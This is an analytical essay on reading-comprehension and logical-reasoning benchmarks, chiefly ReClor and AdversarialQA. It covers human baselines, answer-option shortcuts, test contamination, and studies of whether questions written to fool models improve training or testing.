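| Graduate students | 63.0 | 57.1 | 67.2 |

A model was already at human level overall when ReClor came out. Yu and colleagues emphasised the HARD questions and described performance on them as near random guessing. This was true of GPT, but their best model got more than half of them right.

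Much of that model's success came from training first on RACE, an older dataset, which raised RoBERTa-large's score by 9.5 points overall and 14.3 on HARD. Yu and colleagues had cited RACE as nearly saturated, but it has almost 98,000 questions, while ReClor's training set is small. Some of ReClor's apparent difficulty therefore came from a shortage of training data. With XLNet-large, training on RACE first helped most on simpler question types, such as finding the main point.

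The human score is imprecise. Yu and colleagues drew 100 test questions at random, divided them into ten short tests and gave each test to a different graduate student. The students answered 63 of the 100 questions correctly, which gives a margin of error of about 9.5 points either way, so the model's lead of 2.1 points could be due to chance.

The students' scores on the two parts fit 24 correct answers out of 42 EASY questions and 39 out of 58 HARD ones. On HARD, the margin of error is about 12 points and the students led the best model by 12.9, so the lead is barely significant even before allowing for differences between the ten students. People were probably better than the models on HARD in 2020, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

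### What the split measures

HARD contains only questions that the five models failed to answer reliably from the options, so options-only scores on it should fall below 25%. In an extreme case, a model that picked an arbitrary option for each question and repeated those picks in every run would be right by luck on 250 of the 1,000 questions. All 250 would go into EASY, so the model would score zero on HARD.

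Real runs vary more, but they are not independent guesses, since all four start from the same pre-trained network and use the same training questions. The larger models took no part in the sorting and scored between 21.3% and 24.6% on HARD from the options alone, so the effect on them was evidently small. It may have been greater for the five models that did the sorting, which also appear in the full-text results.

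A HARD score of 25% is weak evidence that a model can't use the passage. Comparing the same model's accuracy with and without the passage and question is a better test. Adding them raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy by 17.5 points on HARD and by 6 on EASY. The model clearly used the text, and used it more when there were fewer clues in the options.

The label EASY is also misleading. It marks questions that a small model could answer without working from the passage. Someone who does work from the passage still has to follow the argument, and the students got only 57% of these questions right.

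Even answering from the options alone can take some reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve large language models only the options from three other tests, which cover school science and university subjects. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on the school science questions.

Balepur and colleagues then examined 180 of the explanations that three models had written while answering the science questions. Some models had used crude clues. When the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, one model correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly. But the models often tried to work out the missing question. Their guess matched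 the real question in meaning 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered wrongly. The models may have remembered some of the questions. Their explanations also may not reflect how they reached their answers, although the explanations passed three standard checks.

*BenchMarker* (2026) turns this distinction into a rule. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if language models answer it from the options alone and their guess at the question is wrong. The rule would need changing for ReClor, because its questions are mostly stock phrases such as "which one of the following is an assumption required by the argument?" A model would instead have to reconstruct the argument in the passage. The small models of 2020 probably couldn't do that and relied on simpler clues, but a modern model might reconstruct much of it from four long options.

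### Models built for logic

ReClor prompted researchers to build new methods. Microsoft's LReasoner finds logical statements in the passage and uses rules of logic to derive further ones. It also trains on passages altered by deleting, reversing or negating one of the statements, as *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (2021) explains.

Bao, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning*, give an example of a question that such rules can solve. Let *K* stand for having keyboard skills, *C* for being able to use a computer and *W* for being able to write essays with a word processor. The passage states that without *K* there is no *C*, and without *C* there is no *W*:

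¬*K* → ¬*C* and ¬*C* → ¬*W*, so ¬*K* → ¬*W*.

A rule called contraposition turns "if not *K*, then not *W*" into "if *W*, then *K*". The correct option is therefore that anyone who can write essays with a word processor has keyboard skills, which the passage never states directly.

Bao and colleagues taught models to recognise such equivalences. Their software converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, applies one of four logical rules and converts the graph back into a sentence. "If Alan is kind, then Bob is clever" becomes "Alan isn't kind if Bob isn't clever". Deleting one "not" gives a false match, "Alan isn't kind if Bob is clever". The model gives the true match a score *h*⁺ and the false one a score *h*⁻, and training reduces the loss

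*L* = −log [exp(*h*⁺) / (exp(*h*⁺) + exp(*h*⁻))].

The loss is 0.13 when the true match scores 2 and the false one scores 0, and 2.13 when the scores are reversed.

Scores on the hidden test rose steadily. *Reading Comprehension On Reclor*, an online list of results, shows 76.1% for an ensemble of LReasoner models and 80.6% for IDoL, which adds training on Wikipedia sentences containing words that signal logical relations. Bao and colleagues later led the official leaderboard and were the first to score above 90%.

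The methods suit the keyboard question better than the headlights question, which has no chain of "if" statements to rearrange. A higher ReClor score could come from better logical reasoning, more general knowledge or better use of clues in the answer options, and the overall score doesn't show which.

The human baseline was still in use in 2024, when *PathReasoner* reported a test score of 64.1% and presented it as surpassing human performance, which "greatly pushes the boundary of machine reasoning". That score is about one percentage point above the students', and RoBERTa-large had already scored 65.1% in 2020 with additional training on RACE.

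### Large language models and other logic tests

General-purpose models soon did well without training on ReClor's questions and format. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) tested both models on ReClor's development questions and three other sets. LogiQA contains questions from China's civil service exams. Experts translated 8,678 of these into English for the original version, according to *Fact-driven Logical Reasoning for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2021). Liu and colleagues used a larger second version and added new questions from 2022 onwards. AR-LSAT contains LSAT puzzles about ordering or grouping people or things, with five options each.

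| Test | People | RoBERTa-base (fine-tuned) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor, development questions | 63.0 | 55.0 | 57.4 | 87.2 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| New civil service questions | 83.0 | 33.2 | 38.4 | 58.5 |
| AR-LSAT | 56.0 | 23.1 | 20.4 | 33.5 |

GPT-4 scored far above the human baseline on ReClor and far below it on LogiQA. It scored only 70.6% on the Chinese version of LogiQA, so translation doesn't explain the shortfall. The human scores come from different groups of people, so they are a poor guide to which test is harder.

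Liu and colleagues emphasise that the models did worse on new material. One possible reason is that GPT-4's training data contained the older questions. However, RoBERTa-base scored 15.5 points lower on the new civil service questions than on the old ones, a slightly larger drop than GPT-4's 13.8. RoBERTa-base is an older, much smaller model that presumably hadn't memorised the test, so the new questions may simply be harder or different in style.

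Models may have memorised parts of ReClor. Yu and colleagues withheld the test answers and scored submissions on a server, but they had collected the questions from open websites and books. The answers to the training and development questions are public.

Newer scores mostly come from those public questions. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, gave 1,000 ReClor training questions to six openly available models that reason before answering. Qwen3-14B got 94% right, Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B both 93%, EXAONE-Deep-32B 84%, Magistral-Small 77% and Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning 56%. These figures leave out failed outputs, such as endless repetition. Counting those as errors lowers Qwen3-14B to 90%, Qwen3-8B to 86% and the Phi model to 45%. On LogiQA the six models scored between 44% and 75%, again excluding failed outputs.

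Newly released exam questions give a cleaner measure. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) used the April 2025 LSAT, which was released after the stated training cutoff of every model tested. Its logical reasoning section is of the kind that supplied many of ReClor's questions, and it includes all five answer options. Ku compared the results with those from ten older tests, which the models may have seen in training.

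| Model | Logical reasoning, April 2025 (50 questions) | Logical reasoning, older tests (633 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 94.0 | 99.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 46.0 | 57.0 |

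The first six models average about 97% on both sets. They may have memorised some old questions, but they would have scored about as well without doing so. QwQ-32B, the only model in both studies, scored about the same on the new LSAT as on ReClor, so its ReClor score was probably not inflated much.

Reasoning before answering helped, but these models did well without it. When Ku switched it off, GPT-5 fell from 99.1% to 95.3% on the older logical reasoning questions, and Claude Opus 4 fell from 97.9% to 94.0%. On the 50 new questions, GPT-5 fell to 92% and Claude Opus 4 to 88%.

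These questions can still separate small models from large ones, but they do little to distinguish the best models from each other. Researchers have been slow to adjust. *LFC-DA* (2025), a paper on another method of generating training data from logical formulas, still selects ReClor and LogiQA as "challenging" datasets.

### Whether hard passages produce hard questions

ReClor's difficulty could come from its dense passages or from the examiners' skill at writing questions. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, studied the effect of the passages by having crowdworkers write 620 multiple-choice questions for each of seven kinds of text. To qualify, a worker had to answer at least four of five ReClor questions correctly.

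The researchers measured difficulty as human accuracy minus the average accuracy of eight models, all versions of RoBERTa or the newer DeBERTa trained on RACE. The table covers questions on which two checkers both agreed with the writer's answer. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the other columns because of rounding.

| Source of the passages | People | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
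| MCTest (children's stories) | 95.8 | 74.7 | 21.1 |
| RACE (school exams) | 94.9 | 76.1 | 18.8 |
| Wikipedia, science | 94.4 | 78.6 | 15.8 |
| ReClor (graduate exams) | 93.2 | 78.5 | 14.8 |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 90.3 | 78.4 | 11.9 |
| Wikipedia, arts | 91.5 | 80.2 | 11.2 |
| *Slate* (magazine articles) | 91.8 | 80.8 | 11.0 |

Sugawara and colleagues expected harder passages to lead to harder questions, but children's stories produced the largest gap. The gap had almost no correlation with a passage's length (0.01) or reading level (−0.08). They conclude that the source does not significantly affect difficulty. That seems too strong, because with roughly 400 questions per source, the ten-point difference between children's stories and *Slate* is probably not due to chance. But someone choosing graduate-level texts to get harder questions would hope for the opposite result.

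The result depends on defining difficulty as the gap between human and model scores, which is small when people and models both find a question hard. By this measure, ReClor's original questions were not difficult at all in 2020, since its best model scored 2.1 points higher than the students. The gap is useful for finding abilities that people have and models lack, but a law school admission exam is supposed to be hard for people too.

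Workers wrote more questions that needed logical reasoning for technical or argumentative passages, such as those from ReClor and *Slate*. Logical and numerical questions were also more common among the questions with the largest gaps. A difficult text can therefore help researchers collect a particular kind of question, even if it doesn't make the questions harder for models overall.

How workers wrote their questions mattered more than the choice of text. For half of the questions, workers tried to write ones a model would get wrong. The average gap was 21.5 points on those questions and 8.8 on the rest.

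## AdversarialQA and questions written to defeat a model

Sugawara and colleagues found their largest gaps between people and models on questions whose writers were trying to fool a model. Bartolo and colleagues had already built a whole dataset this way in 2020, called AdversarialQA. It reuses SQuAD's passages, and a model answered every question incorrectly when a crowdworker wrote it. To test whether such a dataset stays useful once better models arrive, Bartolo and colleagues made three versions using progressively stronger models: BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, all trained on SQuAD. Each version has 12,000 questions, split into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing.

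### How a worker beats the model

Researchers call the method adversarial data collection. For AdversarialQA it went as follows:

1. The worker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the shortest phrase that answers it.
2. The model receives the passage and the question and returns its own answer.
3. A program calculates the F1 between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins, and the worker has to change the question or write a new one.
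4. If it is 40% or lower, the worker wins and the question goes into the dataset.
5. Three other people answer each development and test question. If none of them gives the worker's answer, the researchers throw the question out.

The threshold is low because two correct answers can differ in length. If the worker marks "New York" and the model returns "New York City", the F1 is 80% and the model rightly wins.

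The earlier HotpotQA used adversarial filtering, in which a model sorts questions that people have already written. In AdversarialQA, by contrast, the worker sees each answer the model gives and can probe for a weakness. DROP's question writers also worked against a live model, but their questions could have only certain types of answer.

Workers first completed a training exercise, which the researchers checked by hand. They then earned $2.00 for a batch of up to five questions that defeated the model. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents a question.

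| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's F1 on SQuAD | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Attempts that beat the opponent | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Questions that another person could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human exact match (test questions) | 62.6 | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| Human F1 (test questions) | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD was above the leaderboard's human score, yet crowdworkers trying to write questions it would get wrong succeeded in 44% of their attempts. Some of those successes came from faulty questions. If 82.6% of the successful questions were answerable, about 36% of attempts produced an answerable question that RoBERTa got wrong, a far higher rate than its SQuAD score would suggest.

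Questions written to defeat stronger models were also harder for people. Human F1 on the test questions fell by nearly five points from the BiDAF version to the RoBERTa version, and by about the same amount on the development questions. Human exact match on the test questions rose by 1.3 points from BiDAF to BERT, but with 1,000 questions in each set, a difference that small could easily be chance.

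These human scores are too high because they leave out the questions that all three checkers missed. If we count those as human errors, exact match drops to roughly 55% for the BiDAF and BERT versions and 49% for the RoBERTa version. The scores are also too low in another respect, because each question has only one accepted answer, while SQuAD usually has several. When Bartolo and colleagues marked RoBERTa's SQuAD answers against a single accepted answer, its exact match was 73.2%, compared with 86.9% under the usual rules. People presumably lose points in the same way, so harder questions may not account for the whole gap between human F1 here (78.5%) and on SQuAD (91.2%).

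### What the workers wrote

NLP-progress' *Question answering*, an online guide to datasets, gives an example from each version.

| Opponent | Passage | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | Martin Luther marries Katharina von Bora and writes to Wenceslaus Link that "the Lord has plunged me into marriage" | "In a letter who did Luther credit for his union with Katharina?" | the Lord |
| BERT | The arrangement of electrons in oxygen molecules, and why oxygen reacts slowly with most organic matter | "What are in the orbitals of atoms?" | electrons |
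| RoBERTa | Deforestation in the Amazon; Brazil grows more soybeans than any country except the United States | Which of the two soybean-producing countries is clearing rainforest to increase production? (shortened) | Brazil |

The Luther question is a good one because the words "letter", "credit" and "union" do not occur in the passage, and a system looking for a person's name near the quotation would find Wenceslaus Link. It also shows a weakness of the 40% rule. If a model had answered "the Lord has plunged me into marriage", which contains the right answer, its F1 would have been only 29%, so the worker would have won.

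The other two questions are less impressive. Anyone who remembers some school chemistry can answer the question about orbitals without the passage. The soybean question has a doubtful premise, since the passage reports that most of the lost forest became cattle pasture and that logging reduces the soybean harvest. A reader picks Brazil because it is the only one of the two countries that the passage connects with rainforest.

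Bartolo and colleagues read 100 development questions from each version and 100 from SQuAD. For 57% of the SQuAD questions, the passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question, compared with 8% in the BiDAF version. The new questions paraphrased the passage more and more often required outside knowledge or several facts, especially when they were written against a strong model.

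Comparison questions did not follow that trend. They made up 11% of the sample from the BiDAF version, 1% from the BERT version and 3% from the RoBERTa version, probably because BiDAF was bad at comparisons and the workers noticed. The skills that such a dataset tests therefore depend partly on the weaknesses of the model it was written to defeat.

Workers also avoided the shortcuts that had helped models on SQuAD. They asked fewer "when" questions and chose fewer dates, names and numbers as answers. Their questions shared fewer words with the passage. Most of that drop came with the BiDAF version, where the longest shared run averaged 2.2 words, and stronger opposing models barely changed the overlap. The questions were about ten words long, no longer than those in SQuAD.

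### Retraining the opponent

A question can defeat one copy of a model by luck. To check for this, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each opponent model ten times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random seed. The table gives each type of model's scores on the test questions written against that type.

| Model | Original copy, F1 | Retrained copies, F1 | Retrained copies, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
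| BiDAF | 5.5 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| BERT | 5.3 | 29.4 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa | 5.9 | 26.7 | 16.1 |

The original copies have an exact match of zero by construction. Their F1 is slightly above zero because a worker's question could count as beating the model even if the model's answer overlapped slightly with the correct one.

On average, a retrained BERT answered almost a fifth of the questions exactly right, although it was no better than the model the workers had beaten. Some of the original model's mistakes were chance errors that the retrained models didn't repeat. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several copies of a model as the opponent, so that a question has to defeat more than one.

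Most of the difficulty remained after retraining, however. Retrained RoBERTa models had an F1 of 86.3% on SQuAD with a single accepted answer, but 26.7% on the questions written against RoBERTa. A newer model's score on those questions should be compared with 26.7%, since a model can reach that without improving on RoBERTa.

### Training on questions written against a weaker model

If a dataset's difficulty depends on the model its questions were written to defeat, those questions might be worthless for training a stronger model. Bartolo and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from one source at a time, all about the same passages. They then tested each trained model on all three versions, on SQuAD, and on the parts of DROP and Natural Questions in which the answer is a phrase from the passage. The table shows average F1 scores over ten runs.

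| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF version | BERT version | RoBERTa version | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| BiDAF version | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| BERT version | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa version | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

RoBERTa scored 39.9% on questions written to defeat it after training on questions written against BiDAF, which doesn't use a pre-trained language model. It scored 41.0% after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself, a difference within the variation between training runs. On every other test in the table, training on the BiDAF questions produced higher scores.

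The gain on DROP is less surprising given that DROP's question writers were also trying to defeat BiDAF and that 60% of the sampled DROP questions involved comparisons. The questions in Natural Questions were not written to defeat a model, and there the gain was only about four points with the BiDAF version, and there was no gain with the RoBERTa version.

Training only on adversarial questions lowered RoBERTa's score on the ordinary questions in SQuAD, by 2.8 points with the BiDAF version and by 10.7 with the RoBERTa version. Trained on the RoBERTa version and the full SQuAD training set together, RoBERTa scored 86.5% on SQuAD, about the same as with SQuAD alone, and 45.9% on the questions written against it. A later randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), also found that training on adversarial questions raised scores on all three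 versions.

BiDAF, however, learned almost nothing from the harder questions. After training on the 10,000 questions written against it, it scored 11.6% on the test questions of the same version, and its SQuAD score fell from 54.3% to 20.9%. The same questions improved BERT and RoBERTa, which are newer networks. This qualifies the claim that harder datasets cause progress, because the data could help only after someone had built a model able to learn from it.

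### Whether the questions go out of date

Bartolo and colleagues asked whether adversarial datasets "quickly become outdated" as models improve. For training, their answer is mostly no, as the results for RoBERTa show. For testing, they saw a risk, and their own figures suggest that the BiDAF version was already near the end of its life when they published it. These are the F1 scores of models trained on SQuAD and all three versions together:

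| Test questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF version | 27.0 | 71.0 | 74.1 | 78.5 |
| BERT version | 29.2 | 62.2 | 65.1 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa version | 27.4 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 73.7 |

RoBERTa scored within five points of people on the questions written to defeat BiDAF, but about 20 points behind them on the questions written to defeat RoBERTa. BERT beat RoBERTa on that second set, so such a test may be unfair to the model it was written to defeat.

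Few AdversarialQA scores are available for models from 2025 and 2026. According to Hugging Face, AdversarialQA became the first round of question answering on Dynabench, a website that hosts tests of this kind. In November 2025, HyperAI's *Reading Comprehension On Adversarialqa*, an online list of results, still showed only the three models from 2020, with RoBERTa first at 64.4% overall. The average human F1 over the three versions is 76.4%. Because the list has no newer models, this 12-point gap does not show what current models can do.

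In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested how small changes to the text affected the scores of 13 openly available language models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on all three versions of AdversarialQA. They replaced each passage with the next revision of the same paragraph from Wikipedia's edit history, provided that the accepted answer still appeared in it, and counted a reply as correct if it contained that answer. Scores fell by an average of 11.0% of their original value on the BiDAF version, 12.7% on the BERT version and 11.1% on the RoBERTa version. An average fall on the BiDAF version would take a model from 80% to about 71%. On HotpotQA the average fall was 4.7%.

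The models were evidently less robust to the edits on AdversarialQA than on HotpotQA, and the strength of the model the questions were written to defeat made little difference. But part of the drop in performance may come from flawed edits. An edit can keep the answer but delete another fact that the question depends on, which is more likely when a question draws on several sentences. Wu and colleagues had people check a sample of edited SQuAD 2.0 passages that had caused errors, and 14% of those questions no longer had a valid answer. They did not do this check for AdversarialQA.

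Even if someone published an F1 score for a 2026 model, it would be hard to compare with the scores from 2020, because a prompted language model may give the right answer in a full sentence, which lowers its F1. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on four similar datasets in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. On DROP, Llama 3.1 70B had an exact match of 34.2% and an F1 of 50.8%, but its accuracy was 83.3% when another language model judged the answers. On 1,288 answers that two of the researchers marked by hand, the judge's verdicts had an average correlation of 0.85 with theirs, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match.

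Later models may also have seen the questions in training, because P3, a public collection of prompts on Hugging Face, includes AdversarialQA. The best models of 2026 have very probably passed the human scores of 2020, because older models made no errors on the cleaned HotpotQA and DROP questions. Their distance from the ceiling is unknown, since no one has relabelled AdversarialQA on that scale.

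There is better evidence about how other adversarial datasets aged. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, collected answers from people and from ten models released over several years. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The probability of a correct answer is

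*p* = σ(*γ*(*β* − *θ*)),

where *β* is the skill of the person or model, *θ* is the difficulty of the question, *γ* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If skill equals difficulty, *p* is 50%.

From this they calculate a score for each question:

AdvScore = *μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*).

*μ* is the probability that an above-average person answers correctly minus the probability that an above-average model does. *δ* is disagreement among the most skilled people, which lowers the score because it suggests an ambiguous question. *κ* raises the score if the question separates test-takers well. The score is negative when models do better than people. For Bamboogle, a set of general knowledge questions meant to make models fail, the averages give −0.12/1.11 × 1.93 = −0.21.

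Bamboogle and FM2, a fact-checking dataset, have had negative scores since 2022. TrickMe, a set of trivia questions that people wrote to defeat a model, had the highest score in 2020 but fell sharply, to 0.13 in 2024. AdvQA, a new dataset by Sung and colleagues themselves, scored 0.31 and declined the least, but they had rewarded its writers according to AdvScore, which gave it an advantage on this measure. None of these datasets tests reading a given passage as AdversarialQA does, but they suggest that a few years of progress can remove most of the difficulty that people build into a test by hand.

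The obvious remedy is to repeat the procedure against a current model, but this has become harder. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) reports that people find it difficult to stump large language models, partly because the models know more and partly because it is less clear how they arrive at an answer. Workers had already needed more attempts to beat RoBERTa than to beat BiDAF, and a larger share of the questions that beat RoBERTa were ones nobody else could answer.

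## A randomised trial of adversarial question writing

Bartolo and colleagues found that models can learn from questions written to defeat another model, but their datasets differed from SQuAD in more than the adversarial method. Other crowdworkers had written the SQuAD questions four years earlier, under different rules and for different pay. Kaushik and three colleagues removed these differences in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write adversarial or ordinary questions about the same passages, then compared models trained on the two sets of questions.

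### Three groups of writers

The trial used 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and 741 crowdworkers wrote the questions. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a pre-trained model of similar size), and a third wrote questions with no model involved. All three groups got nearly the same instructions, and writers earned 75 cents for five questions about a passage. Writers in the adversarial groups saw the model's answer and got a 15-cent bonus for each question on which its F1 was below 40%, so fooling it all five times doubled their pay. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced about 150,000 questions.

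Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the questions came about. For each passage with at least one question that fooled BERT, they counted the fooling questions, *k* out of five, and took:

- the *k* questions that fooled BERT;
- *k* questions drawn at random from the five that the adversarial writer produced, whether or not they fooled BERT;
- *k* questions drawn at random from the ordinary ones about the same passage.

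This gave three training sets of 11,330 questions each. Comparing the random adversarial draw with the ordinary questions shows the effect of asking people to fool a model, and comparing it with the fooling questions shows the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded. The fooling questions average 3.3 per passage, so well over half of the random draw probably fooled BERT too, which makes the second comparison less sharp.

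### Better on adversarial tests, worse on most others

The table shows exact-match scores for RoBERTa after training on each set, averaged over ten runs. The top three rows are the versions of AdversarialQA. The other twelve datasets come from MRQA, a 2019 competition that put them all in the span format.

| Test | Fooled BERT | Random adversarial draw | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, RoBERTa version | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
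| AdversarialQA, BERT version | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| AdversarialQA, BiDAF version | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| RACE | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| HotpotQA | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Relation Extraction | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| DuoRC | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
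| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TextbookQA | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| *Average of the twelve* | *38.0* | *42.6* | *43.9* |

On AdversarialQA, the model trained on adversarial questions clearly beat the one trained on ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues report leads of 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points, although their table implies 10.2 for the BERT version. On the other datasets, the model trained on adversarial questions did worse in eleven of twelve comparisons, often by about ten points. It did better only on DROP, whose questions people had also written to fool a model.

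The result holds for other combinations of models, though its size varies. BERT scored lower on all twelve datasets when trained on the fooling questions than when trained on the ordinary ones, and by more than ten points on seven of them. RoBERTa scored lower on ten of the twelve when trained on questions that had fooled ELECTRA, but the average gap was only 2.3 points.

In practice, developers would usually add new questions to the data they already have. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the twelve datasets after training on 23,100 existing examples from Natural Questions. Adding the ordinary questions raised this to 47.7% and adding the random adversarial draw raised it to 47.0%, but adding the fooling questions lowered it to 42.2%. The developers would have done better to leave them out. (ELECTRA's published scores for such mixtures repeat BERT's almost exactly on eleven of the twelve datasets,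 which looks like a copying error.)

### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the adversarial process may matter more than whether a question fools the model. This fits their results on AdversarialQA, where the random draw did about as well as the fooling questions. But it does not fit their results on the other twelve datasets, where asking people to fool BERT lowered RoBERTa's score by an average of 1.3 points, and keeping only the questions that succeeded lowered it by another 4.6.

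Faulty questions may be part of the reason. If a writer highlights the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly will count as fooled, so selecting questions that fool the model also selects faulty ones. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded all the questions by any writer who failed too many checks. This would remove the work of careless writers but miss most of the occasional errors made by careful ones.

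The selection also changes what the questions are about. Among 1,130 development questions from each set, the number beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the ordinary set to 103 in the random adversarial draw and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. "Who" questions fell from 220 to 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so writers avoided asking about them, and the selection then removed many of the questions that remained. A model trained on the selected questions therefore gets less practice with two of the most common kinds of question.

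Adversarial writers also asked more questions that needed numerical reasoning, which probably helps explain the gain on DROP. In samples of 100, Kaushik and colleagues counted 7 such questions in the ordinary set, 18 in the random draw and 11 among the questions that fooled the model. One writer asked for the number in the passage that is "one digit less than the largest number". To prevent such distortions, the researchers suggest having people edit existing questions until the model fails, instead of writing new ones.

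Random assignment makes the trial strong evidence that asking people to fool a model changed the training data and the resulting scores. The trial is weaker evidence about the effect of actually fooling the model, because researchers could not randomly assign which questions would do so. The sets were the same size, but writers earned twice as much for a question that fooled the model as for an ordinary one, so an equal budget would have favoured ordinary questions even more.

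These results concern the questions' value as training data, and a question that is poor for training can still be a good test. The trial also used very short passages from one source, models fine-tuned on about 11,000 to 38,000 examples, and a single round of question writing against adversary models that stayed fixed.

### Twenty rounds against an improving model

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round of adversarial data was too few. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the ANLI dataset, had already reported record scores on existing inference benchmarks after training on three rounds. Wallace and colleagues ran twenty rounds, which they made affordable by using only ten paragraphs, taken from old books, and a simple inference task in which a sentence either follows from the paragraph or doesn't.

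In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences under each of three conditions. Some had no model to fool, some tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and some tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything collected so far. For a paragraph about the physicist Michael Faraday, a last-round sentence written without a model says that his mother was called Margaret. One written against the retrained model says that he "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires counting to check.

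At least three other people labelled each sentence, and the researchers kept only sentences with near-unanimous agreement, about 7,000 per condition. For the final test, they and five other specialists wrote 1,000 new sentences about the same paragraphs without using a model, and discarded 21 whose labels were unclear.

The ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds, but their benefit soon levelled off. After twenty rounds, the sentences written against the retrained model produced the highest accuracy, 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the ordinary sentences, which implies about 79% accuracy for the ordinary ones. The sentences written against the unchanging model came in between, so part of the gain did not depend on retraining the model they were written against. People scored 93.2%.

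The adversarial sentences also helped ALBERT, another pre-trained model, although nobody had written them against it. ALBERT reached 83.1% with the ordinary sentences, 84.6% with those written against the fixed model and 85.8% with those written against the retrained one. Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues argue that they were still better value because further ordinary sentences added so little.

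They attribute the gain to greater variety and fewer shortcuts. Sentences written against the retrained model were longer than the ordinary ones (12.1 words on average, compared with 10.1) and contained about 10% more distinct word pairs. A model given the sentence without the paragraph labelled 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary ones. The difference in shortcuts is smaller than these figures suggest, because always choosing the more common label would score about 54.6% on the first set and 58.5% on the second. The sentence-only model beat those baselines by 15 and 17 points.

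### Why the two experiments can both be right

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding a phrase in a passage | Judging whether a sentence follows |
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Passages used for training | 3,412 (BERT sets) | 10 |
| Training items per passage | 3.3 | About 700 |
| Adversarial items kept | Only successes, or a random draw | All that passed checking |
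| Main test | Other datasets | New sentences about the same passages |

In their main tests, Wallace and colleagues measured whether a model had improved at judging sentences about ten paragraphs that featured heavily in its training, while Kaushik and colleagues measured whether it had improved at reading other material. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside test sets, accuracy was about the same with all three kinds of training data as it was for the model they had started with. So neither experiment found that adversarial writing made models generally better at reading unfamiliar texts.

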